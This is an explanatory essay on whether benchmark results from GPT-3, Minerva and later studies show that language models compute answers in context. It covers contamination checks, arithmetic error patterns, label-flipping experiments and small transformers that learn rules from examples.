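# Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Benchmark Results as Evidence of In-Context Computation in Language Models

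## What the claim says and how a test score is meant to support it

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Since 2020 researchers have tested these models on arithmetic, word puzzles and mathematics problems, and many readers have taken the scores as evidence that the models can carry out demanding calculations on material that appears only in the question. People often base that claim on two papers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested it with a few solved examples before each question. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) presented Minerva, a Google model with additional training on scientific and mathematical text, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Newer models have long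 since surpassed both, but people still use test scores as evidence of calculation in much the same way.

### From text to answer

Before a model reads any text, a program splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model reads or writes as single units. The splits can be arbitrary. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of GPT-3, which treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into "9" and "41". They think this explains much of why language models can struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers.

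How a model processes tokens depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training, the weights stay fixed. Typing in a question changes only the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token, including what it has already written.

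The network produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A mechanism called attention lets it draw on earlier tokens and give more weight to some than to others. At the end of the pass, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The chosen token becomes part of the context for the next pass, so an answer of thirty tokens takes thirty passes.

A prompt is the text that a user supplies to a model. A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, followed by a question. Millière and Buckner describe a prompt with several English sentences and their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, which the model continues in French. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" when performance on a task improves because of material in the context, without any change to the model's weights. In-context computation means working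 out an answer from material in the context while the model runs, rather than recalling a stored answer. It can occur without in-context learning, as when a model multiplies two numbers without being given any examples. If a model's score rises only because the examples show that a bare number is an acceptable answer, the model has learned in context by this definition, but it may have computed nothing that it could not compute before.

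A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring, and readers need to know the rule to interpret a score. The simplest rule gives the percentage of problems the model answers correctly in one attempt. Under majority voting, testers sample many solutions to each problem and score the most common final answer. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions has the right answer.

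### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from a score to in-context computation runs like this:

1. The model answers many problems of some kind correctly.
2. Its weights did not already hold those answers.
3. The problems take several operations each, and later operations need the results of earlier ones.
4. So the model carried out those operations while it ran.

A person might calculate 47 × 36 by working out 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adding the two to get 1,692. If a model that had never stored that product answers 1,692, some process during its run must have produced the answer, as the partial products and the addition do for the person.

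One group of objections concerns what counts as success. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a lucky result after faulty steps gets full credit. A high pass@k shows that the model often produced a right answer in at least one of k attempts, but not whether it could have identified which attempt was right.

A model could score well by recalling memorised answers, which would undermine the claim that its weights did not hold them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, programmed in advance with a good reply to anything a questioner might say. It would converse like a person but would only be looking up replies. Millière and Buckner propose treating the idea that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis. They argue against it, but take it seriously for two reasons. The training text covers a significant part of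 the internet, and experiments have shown that deep networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples, where there is no rule to learn. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, is therefore a real possibility for any public benchmark.

There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large training set could plausibly include the sums of most of them. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so it is hard to believe that a model has stored every sum. Word problems can't be counted this way. Millière and Buckner call it near-impossible to rule out that the training sets of models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 contain the sentence pattern being tested. Researchers who want certainty on this point build artificial tasks instead. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues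 (2023) trained small networks on number sequences and drew a new random rule for each sequence, so that no memorised rule would work. This rules out memorisation as an explanation, but the task is further from language, as they acknowledge.

The premise about memory applies only to the answers, not to the facts used to work them out. A model that works out 47 × 36 may well recall that 7 × 6 is 42, just as a schoolchild does, and still reach a result it had not memorized. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, even write that essentially all reasoning by language models relies to some degree on information from outside the prompt.

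Shortcuts undermine the claim that the problems take several dependent operations. If a multiple-choice test asks for 47 × 36 and offers 1,692 beside three numbers that end in other digits, a model can find the answer from 7 × 6 = 42 without computing the partial products. The number of steps in a textbook solution is therefore only an upper bound on the number an item requires, and often a loose one.

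The fact that a model only predicts the next token does not show that it cannot calculate. A popular objection makes this inference without disputing any of the steps, and Millière and Buckner call this pattern of argument the Redescription Fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The objection would need evidence that a next-token predictor cannot implement the calculation in question.

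### Three readings of the conclusion

People who accept the conclusion can still mean quite different things by it. Three readings need separate names, because they call for different evidence:

- (a) The model calculates something specific to the input.
- (b) The model runs a general procedure for the task, that is, a method that gives the right answer for every input of a kind, including longer inputs than those seen in training.
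- (c) The model learns a new task within the context.

Reading (a) would be trivial if any processing counted, since even a lookup depends on the input. To be informative, it must require that the network form intermediate results and that the answer depend on them. A model could still satisfy (a) without satisfying (b). For example, it could estimate the rough size of a product one way, find the last digit another way, and combine the two. It could then be right on most two-digit problems but fail on eight-digit ones. A benchmark whose problems are all about the same size can't distinguish this method from the procedure in (b).

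For reading (c), the solved examples in the prompt matter most, and they can serve two purposes. In task recognition, the examples only identify a task that the model already learned in training. For example, a few English sentences with French translations are enough to indicate translation, but not to teach the model French. In task learning, the model uses the prompt to acquire a mapping from inputs to answers that training did not supply. Suppose a prompt gives 3 ∘ 4 = 10, 5 ∘ 2 = 12 and 1 ∘ 6 = 8, then asks for 7 ∘ 3. The symbol has no standard meaning that would help, so the model has to find the rule (double the first number and add the second) to reach 17. Even here the distinction is unclear, because training may have included many such puzzles, and a model may have learned how to search through simple formulas.

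Readings (b) and (c) could each be true without the other. A network might infer a simple made-up rule from examples but have no general method for long multiplication, or it might add numbers of any length but be unable to pick up a new rule. The evidence for (c) is uneven. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes one account of in-context learning, called learned optimisation, in which training installs a second learning algorithm inside the network, which then works on the data in the context. The survey found "overwhelming evidence" that networks of the type used for language models can solve simple learning tasks this way, but "very limited investigation" of more complex ones. Researchers disagreed about which algorithm the network uses even for linear regression, where it only has to fit a straight-line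 relation to data points.

The calculation may happen inside one pass, where the fixed number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another, or across text that the model writes. A model that writes "47 × 30 = 1,410" puts that product into its context, where every later pass can read it and build on it. Intermediate steps written before the final answer are called a chain of thought, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. Both kinds of calculation count as in-context computation, but they support different claims about the network. Success with written steps does not show what the model can do in one pass, and the presence of those steps does not prove that the answer depended on them.

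### How authors cite the two papers

The claim tends to get stronger as it passes from paper to paper. Von Oswald and colleagues write that Brown and colleagues "established in-context learning in large autoregressive language models", and showed that such models "can solve new tasks" from a few labelled examples. If "new" means that nobody specifically trained the model on the task, translation qualifies and task recognition would explain the result. If it means that training did not supply the task in any form, the sentence expresses reading (c). Von Oswald and colleagues' own experiments use tasks of the second kind, since every sequence followed a fresh rule.

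Millière and Buckner cite Brown and colleagues for the term "in-context learning" and describe the ability as "a form of on-the-fly 'learning' or adaptation". In the same paragraph they also describe it in more deflationary terms as pattern completion, in which the model continues a familiar kind of problem as its training would lead one to expect. They cite Lewkowycz and colleagues in a list of applications, for "providing answers to math problems". That phrase describes the model's output, so it is consistent with all three readings and with Blockhead.

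Two other papers on what language models can infer rely less on the GPT-3 and Minerva papers than one might expect. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) cite Brown and colleagues for progress in "sample efficiency", meaning how little data a system needs to learn something. For "multi-step reasoning" they cite the paper on Google's PaLM model, and they do not cite the Minerva paper (Lewkowycz and colleagues, 2022). They use neither GPT-3 nor Minerva as evidence of in-context reasoning. When they discuss algorithms inside the network, in a passage added after first publication, they cite von Oswald and colleagues. Berglund and colleagues do not cite the Minerva paper either. In the body of their article, they cite Brown and colleagues as the source of the GPT-3 models they used and, with two other papers, for the observation that some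 abilities emerge only at a certain scale.

### Performance and competence

A score records performance, which is what a system did on a particular occasion under particular conditions. Competence is the underlying ability we want to infer from the score. *Performance vs. competence in human-machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied this distinction, long familiar in psychology and linguistics, to comparisons between people and machines. A system can score well without having the ability, or score poorly despite having it.

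Berglund and colleagues illustrate how one performance can have several sources. They imagine a model that answers a question in German. The model may be following an instruction in the prompt, reproducing a memorised training example that matches the prompt exactly, or combining the prompt with a training document that describes a chatbot as German-speaking and shares no keywords with the question. A test that scored only the output would give full marks in all three cases.

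A low score can also mislead, because a model may write a correct answer in words when the scoring program accepts only digits, or a test may require an immediate answer to a problem the model could solve by writing out steps. A model may also show knowledge on one test but not on another. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on many paraphrased descriptions of fictitious chatbots, then tested whether the models could repeat a description and whether they could act on it. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions about as well as possible, but the largest, trained on the paraphrases alone, acted on them correctly in only 17% of cases, compared with about 2% for the same model without the training. Someone who saw only the second test might have concluded that the weights did not contain the information.

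Better test design, such as changing the numbers in a problem or making it longer, can narrow the gap between performance and competence. Millière and Buckner doubt that behavioural evidence alone will close it, and they also want evidence about how the models process information internally. This doubt applies especially to GPT-3 and Minerva, which are known mainly for their benchmark scores.

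## GPT-3's arithmetic and word puzzles with examples in the prompt

The GPT-3 paper's most relevant evidence on in-context computation comes from a set of tasks designed to test whether the model could do simple reasoning on the spot, or adapt to a pattern that was probably not in its training data. Most of the paper's benchmarks, such as translation, trivia questions and reading comprehension, have little to do with calculation. Brown and colleagues gave the reasoning and adaptation tasks to eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained the largest, a 96-layer model called GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens of text.

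"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on each task under three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction or a question. The one-shot prompt also included one solved example, and the few-shot prompt included 50 for arithmetic and 100 for the word puzzles.

### Ten arithmetic tasks

Eight of the ten arithmetic tasks test addition or subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits. The ninth tests multiplication of numbers with up to two digits, and the tenth combines three one-digit numbers with brackets, as in 6 + (4 × 8). Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems for each task, phrased them as questions ("What is 48 plus 76?") and accepted only the exact answer. The solved examples showed only a question and its final answer, so GPT-3 had no written steps to build on and had to do any calculation in the few passes that produced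 the answer.

With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions correctly. On three digits it scored 80.2% for addition and 94.2% for subtraction. Its accuracy fell to 25–26% on four digits and 9–10% on five. It got 29.2% of the multiplications right.

GPT-3's score of 21.3% on the bracketed problems is surprisingly low, since only about 9,000 such problems exist and each operation is very easy on its own. But the second operation needs the result of the first. The argument from scores to computation relies on this kind of dependence, and GPT-3 mostly failed the task where it is plainest.

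The smaller models did much worse. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 with no examples did better than any smaller model with 50, so much of the difference was already in the weights. The 13-billion-weight model's score on two-digit addition rose from 15.4% with no examples to 73.0% with one, then fell to 55.5% with 50, which should not have happened if the examples were teaching it to add.

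### Five word puzzles

For the word puzzles, Brown and colleagues took 10,000 very common words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted each one and asked for the original. They used five kinds of distortion:

- cycling the letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably")
- scrambling all letters except the first and last ("criroptuon" for "corruption")
- scrambling all letters except the first two and last two ("opoepnnt" for "opponent")
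- inserting a random symbol or space between letters ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession")
- reversing the word ("stcejbo" for "objects")

The table gives GPT-3's scores on these puzzles, with three of the arithmetic tasks for comparison.

| Task | No examples | One example | 50 or 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
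| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Cycled letters | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, two letters fixed | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Anagram, four letters fixed | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Inserted symbols | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reversed words | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

A second run with other random examples in the prompt gave few-shot puzzle scores within one percentage point of these.

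GPT-3 could rarely solve a puzzle from the instruction alone, but with 100 examples it solved two-thirds of the puzzles with inserted symbols. Brown and colleagues conclude that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". They reason that a model that cannot do a task without examples does not have it ready-made in its weights. They also argue that puzzles this artificial are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, though they cannot confirm this with certainty.

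The wording of the instruction weakens this inference. All five puzzles used the same instruction, which asked the model to unscramble the letters into a word and write that word. It does not mention cycling or reversal, and for the symbol puzzle (for example, "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l") it is misleading and might confuse a person too, because the letters are already in order. A single example makes the task clear, and adding one raised GPT-3's score on that puzzle from 8% to 45%. GPT-3 may have scored low without examples because it lacked the skill, or only because the instruction did not make clear which skill to use.

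The puzzles are better evidence of computation than of learning. GPT-3 reads tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so to solve the puzzles it has to use information about individual letters, which it does not normally read separately. The cycled words and anagrams also have no fixed rule for recovering the original word, so the solver has to find an arrangement that is a word, which Brown and colleagues describe as a search.

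A fixed rule completely solves reversal, however, and none of the eight models could do it. GPT-3 solved about 44 words in 10,000. Reversal should be easier than an anagram for a general method of moving letters around. These results fit better with a model that identifies common words from partial clues, such as a familiar beginning and ending, than with one that carries out the manipulation in the puzzle. A model that identifies words this way would still be processing its input, but its score would depend heavily on the words being common, as all the words in these puzzles were.

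The paper's other tests of this kind are less like calculation. On 374 multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2% with examples and 53.7% without, against an average of 57% for college applicants. Brown and colleagues also had GPT-3 correct errors in English sentences and write short news articles, which readers could tell from real ones with only 52% accuracy. In another test, they defined made-up words, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument, and asked GPT-3 to use each in a sentence. This test comes close to reading (c), learning something new within the context, because the definitions could not have come from training. GPT-3 wrote only five sentences, all at least plausible. In a May 2020 post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the blogger nostalgebraist thought this experiment more remarkable than most of the others and could not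 see why nobody had run it on a larger sample.

### Checks for memorised answers

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for each of their three-digit addition problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They searched for the subtraction problems in the same way, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so the matches could account for about 1% of those correct answers.

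A search for two exact forms will miss many sums written in other ways, such as in a table of accounts, a column of figures or a sentence like "275 more joined the 348 already there, which made 623". But for memory to explain the 80% score on three-digit addition, those other forms would have to cover nearly a hundred times as many of the problems as the search found, which seems unlikely. There are far fewer pairs of two-digit numbers, so the perfect score on two-digit addition is weaker evidence of calculation.

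A second check covered most of the benchmarks in the paper. The researchers had meant to remove test material from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they measured how the remaining overlap affected the results. They generally flagged a test item if a run of up to 13 consecutive words from it also appeared in the training data. They then scored GPT-3 again on only the unflagged items, the "clean" subset. A lower score there would suggest that memorization had inflated the original score.

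"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flags more than half of the items in a quarter of its benchmarks as possibly present in the training data, but removing the flagged items hardly changed most scores. Many flags were false alarms, as when the training data contained a passage from a reading test but not the questions about it. The paper puts a warning asterisk on its results for PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and for Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of the Winograd items. The paper leaves out several language-modelling datasets that were almost entirely in the training data. It also notes that the unflagged items may be easier or harder than the full test for unrelated reasons, which could hide an effect of memorization.

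The word puzzles are too short for 13-word matches, so Brown and colleagues checked for overlap with the training data using two-word matches for most puzzles and seven-word matches for those with inserted symbols. On the anagrams with four fixed letters, GPT-3 scored 76.2% on the 705 flagged items, 37.4% on the clean ones and 40.2% overall. The researchers found that the flagged items were mostly trivial cases, such as words that the scrambling had left unchanged, rather than solved anagrams from the web. Even if memorization explained the whole gap between flagged and clean items, it would have added less than three points to the overall score.

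The clean subsets provide no evidence about arithmetic, because the published overlap statistics leave out all ten arithmetic tasks. The 13-word rule would not have suited these tasks, since "What is 48 plus 76?" is shorter than 13 words even with its answer. The argument that GPT-3 did not recall memorized arithmetic answers therefore depends on the search for three-digit problems and on the kind of mistakes it made.

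### The missed carry

Brown and colleagues inspected GPT-3's wrong answers and found that it often failed to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that the model was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table".

To add 348 and 275, one starts with the units column, where 8 + 5 = 13, and writes 3 and carries 1. In the tens column, 4 + 7 plus the carried 1 makes 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. In the hundreds column, 3 + 2 plus the carried 1 makes 6, so the answer is 623. Someone who forgets to carry both times gets 513.

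The answer 513 for 348 + 275 is the sum without the carries, an error that makes sense only if something handled the columns separately. If the model were looking up whole sums in a table, an entry for this problem would presumably be 623. Without an entry, the model would have to guess or borrow the answer to a similar problem, and nothing about that process would make the answer wrong by exactly the missing carries.

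But a model could also memorise the columns. There are only 100 sums of two single digits, and they are common in text. Given 348 + 275, a model could recall that 8 + 5 ends in 3, 4 + 7 ends in 1 and 3 + 2 is 5, and write 513 instead of 623. We would expect missed carries like these from a model that recalls each column separately. Such a model would work out something specific to the input, but it would not be following the procedure for addition, which links the columns by carrying.

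Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so a model that never carried would get 55% of two-digit additions right, about 30% of three-digit ones (0.55 × 0.55), 17% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. GPT-3 scored 80% on three digits, so it must have taken account of carries most of the time on numbers of that size. On five digits it scored 9.3%, about the same as a model that never carries. This does not prove that GPT-3 dropped every carry in the longer problems, because other mistakes could lead to the same score. A count of wrong answers by type would settle the question, but the paper reports only that missed carries were common.

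### Accuracy falls as the numbers get longer

Brown and colleagues read GPT-3's scores on four- and five-digit arithmetic as a sign of "at least some capacity to generalize to larger numbers of digits". Muffo, Cocco and Bertino (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argue that if GPT-3 had learned column addition, it should not struggle with five digits, because the method is the same as for two. Zong and Krishnamachari (2022), in *A Survey on GPT-3*, also describe the model as strong in arithmetic only for numbers of at most three digits.

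GPT-3's accuracy falls too steeply on longer problems to be explained only by occasional slips in a correct procedure. Longer problems do offer more chances to slip, and people make more mistakes on them too, but the decline would be more gradual. If GPT-3 got each column right with the same probability, its 80.2% on three digits would imply about 93% per column. The table compares the scores this would produce with GPT-3's actual scores and with those of a model that never carries.

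| Addition | GPT-3, 50 examples | Same error rate in every column | Never carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 100% | 86% | 55% |
| Three digits | 80.2% | 80% | 30% |
| Four digits | 25.5% | 75% | 17% |
| Five digits | 9.3% | 69% | 9% |

GPT-3's accuracy drops between three-digit and four-digit arithmetic, which may be due to the arbitrary way tokens split numbers rather than to the arithmetic itself. When two long numbers are split in different places, the model has to work out which digits belong in the same column before adding them. It might be able to carry correctly and still fail to align the digits.

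Muffo and colleagues took a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, trained it further on 12,000 addition problems, and gave it the same test problems as GPT-3. When the training problems showed only the numbers and the result, the model got none of the five-digit additions right. When they taught it to rewrite each number with spaces between the digits before adding, it got 58% right, and when they taught it to label each digit as units, tens, hundreds and so on, it got 73%. So a much smaller model can do well on five-digit addition if it has access to the individual digits. However, the two successful formats also had the model write out intermediate text, which GPT-3 did not do. The training problems also included five-digit numbers, so the 73% is not evidence of a method that works for any length.

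Results from another model also support the objection from length. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on additions with up to nine digits and also concluded that the model had not learned a general rule. For GPT-3, the steep fall in accuracy is good evidence against reading (b), a general procedure, at least when numbers are in ordinary notation and the model writes no intermediate steps, but it doesn't rule out reading (a).

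### Learning a task or recognising it

Even if GPT-3 calculates, the examples in the prompt may not have taught it anything. According to nostalgebraist, arithmetic is a poor test of whether they did. If GPT-3 learned arithmetic from its training text, the examples can only show that the prompt is about ordinary arithmetic, and one or two should be enough. After forty-nine correct sums, a fiftieth rules out only absurd systems that agree with addition nearly everywhere. Examples would matter a great deal if GPT-3 could work out the rules of any formal system, including invented arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else. That would be a far more striking ability, but ordinary sums cannot test for it.

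The scores partly support the idea that examples help by identifying the task. On two-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 76.9% with no examples and 99.6% with one, which left almost no room for more examples to help. The Gemma experiments also found only marginal changes after the second example. On four-digit addition, though, GPT-3 rose from 14.0% with one example to 25.5% with fifty, and it is hard to see how identifying the task could explain that gain.

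Muffo and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-3 a method through the prompt. They gave it four worked examples that split each number into units, tens and hundreds, added these and recombined the results. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 100% to 3%, and it got every addition and subtraction with three or more digits wrong. They suspect that the long prompt distracted the model and that the unfamiliar format kept it from using calculations it had seen in training. The comparison with the original test is rough, because they used 100 problems per task, gave far fewer examples in the prompt and sampled tokens more randomly. Still, a model that readily learns a procedure from a demonstration would probably have done better.

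Brown and colleagues list as a limitation that they are uncertain whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from scratch when it reads the examples or recognises tasks it learned in training. They describe a spectrum from examples that look just like the training data, through familiar tasks in an unfamiliar format, to skills the model acquires entirely from the prompt. They write that translation must come from training, while word scrambling and tasks with made-up words seem especially likely to be new learning. They do not say where arithmetic belongs on this spectrum, but in reporting the arithmetic scores they write that the gains from examples show the importance of adapting to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task".

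## How examples in the prompt change what a model does

After the GPT-3 paper, researchers tested in two ways whether examples teach a model a task or only help it recognise one. Some altered the examples, for instance by giving them wrong answers, and measured how language models' scores changed. Others trained small networks on problems that recognition could not solve, then studied how the networks solved them. Recognition explains much of the effect of examples on smaller language models. Larger ones can also learn a new mapping from inputs to answers, though usually a simple one.

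### Choosing among known tasks

According to one theory, the examples in a prompt only help the model identify the task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't contain Curie's nationality, so the model must have learned it in training. The examples only indicate that the next word should be a nationality rather than, say, an occupation.

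The theory also explains where this ability could come from. Many documents keep to one topic and one format, and a model predicts their text better if it identifies the kind of document early. For example, a short biography might usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The model can use the same skill to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

Since the model cannot be certain of the task, its prediction averages over all the tasks it might be facing:

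p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | task, prompt) p(task | prompt) d(task)

The first factor on the right is the probability of an output if the task were known, and the second is the probability of that task given the prompt. The integral adds up their product over every task. This is Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each possibility and raises it for the possibilities that fit the evidence.

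Suppose a model considers only two tasks, naming a person's occupation (prior probability 90%) and naming their nationality (10%), and each example in the prompt is ten times as likely if the task is nationality. One example raises the probability of nationality from 10% to 53%, a second raises it to 92% and a third to 99%. From then on, the average over both tasks is almost the same as the answer for nationality alone. The odds of a wrong task shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, so the first few examples should help most, as the first one did when GPT-3 added two-digit numbers.

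Prompts contain jumps that a biography would not, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's error still falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more information about the task than the jumps obscure. The proof needs strong assumptions. Each training document must come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each one, and the language model must fit the training text perfectly. The task in the prompt must also belong to the family of tasks behind the training documents, so the theory does not cover tasks that were absent from training.

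Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and this effect depended on the shared hidden task behind each training document. Both transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from the examples. In some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few, as GPT-3 sometimes had.

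It is less clear that language models follow the formula exactly. If a Bayesian treats the order of examples as irrelevant, adding examples they made up themselves should not change their predictions on average, because those examples contain no new information. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistical models, cites one study in which language models broke this rule and another that found their behaviour consistent with Bayesian learning. But a model could use examples to choose among known tasks without getting the probabilities exactly right.

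### Wrong labels and meaningless labels

If examples only identify the task, their answers should not have to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 datasets of multiple-choice or classification tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, including GPT-3, and a standard prompt of 16 examples. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

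A random label is right half the time when there are only two possible labels, so the prompts still contained some correct pairs. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a model with additional training on prompts that contain examples, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

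Other features of the examples mattered more than correct labels. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly from the input. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out. However, their tasks all offered a small set of answers, so the result does not show that GPT-3 would have added as accurately if its fifty example sums had been wrong.

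*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used two sharper tests. One flipped the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The other replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". The table shows how two imaginary models would respond to each kind of prompt: one that could only recognise tasks, and one that relied entirely on the pairs in the prompt.

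| Labels in the prompt | Label for "a wonderful film" | Model that only recognises tasks | Model that relies only on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | does well | does well |
| Random | positive or negative | does well | guesses |
| Flipped | negative | does well | gets nearly everything wrong |
| Meaningless | foo | guesses | does well |

Real models fell between these extremes, and size made a large difference. With 16 examples per label, text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Following the flipped labels perfectly would have produced a score of 9.7%, so the model mostly, but not always, adopted the reversed meaning. Small models' scores hardly changed. GPT-3's score fell only to about chance, which suggests that the flipped labels cancelled the meanings it had learned for "positive" and "negative" without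 replacing them.

Replacing the ordinary labels with meaningless ones, "foo" and "bar", also hurt small models a lot but the largest models very little. With these labels, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored no better than chance with 8 billion or 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion.

Additional training can improve one of the two abilities while weakening the other. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM's score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points but made PaLM models worse at following flipped labels. When every label was flipped, the untuned models' accuracy against the true labels fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models' accuracy never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning strengthens both the ability to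 learn from examples and the reliance on prior knowledge, the second more than the first. Most models in use today have had some training of this sort, so results from models without it may not hold for them.

### Separating recognition from learning

The studies by Min and Wei may have measured different abilities, which would explain why they appear to conflict. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples. Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately, on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. To measure recognition, they used prompts with random labels, because the pairs contained nothing reliable to learn. To measure learning, they removed all instructions and used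 numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They reassigned these labels at random for each prompt, because the models had learned in training to associate even "0" slightly with "negative".

Recognition worked at every model size but hardly improved with more weights or more examples. With eight randomly labelled examples, a 350-million-weight GPT-3 model scored about ten points above guessing. Small models mostly scored lower with abstract labels than with random ones, and more examples did not help. In large models, scores with abstract labels kept rising as examples were added. With 16 examples, the full-sized GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary prompts and correct labels.

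GPT-3 can therefore learn new names for categories, even though Wei and colleagues group it with the small models because it could not follow flipped labels. A number has almost no prior meaning for the task, but "negative" has a strong one that a model must override to follow a flipped label.

But these tests require only a little learning. A language model can already tell praise from complaint. It has to identify sentiment, rather than length or subject, as what separates the examples into two groups, and then learn which group is called 0 and which is called 1, a choice between only two possibilities. Learning the rule behind a made-up arithmetic operation would require much more. Pan and colleagues' own results suggest this limit, because scores with abstract labels rose more slowly on the harder task of judging how two sentences relate than on sentiment. They also concede that what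 they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model links the pattern in the examples to a concept from training.

The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed models through training and found that recognition and learning competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did with examples in the prompt. The researchers also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a model with more than twice as many weights.

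### Small networks that learn a rule from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) wanted to be sure that a task was new to the model, so in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* they trained a transformer from scratch on numbers alone. It had 9.5 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's number. Each training sequence came from a new linear function, which multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own coefficient and added up the results. The model was given pairs of inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for the next input.

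Twenty exact examples are enough to determine the function's 20 coefficients, and least squares, the standard method, then makes no error. The trained network had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. It did this for functions it had never seen, in a single pass with its weights fixed.

The network could not have achieved these scores by memorizing functions. It was trained on 32 million functions, but storing them all and picking the one closest to the test function would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a version on only 10,000 different functions. Picking the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5, yet this version did nearly as well as the first. The network also handled noisy examples and query inputs from a different region than the examples, though neither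 had occurred in training.

The same approach worked for more complicated rules. Networks trained on small decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to the answer, learned new trees from 100 examples and did better than standard tree-learning algorithms. These results meet the strict definition of task learning, because the networks had been trained on that kind of function but not on the particular one in the prompt.

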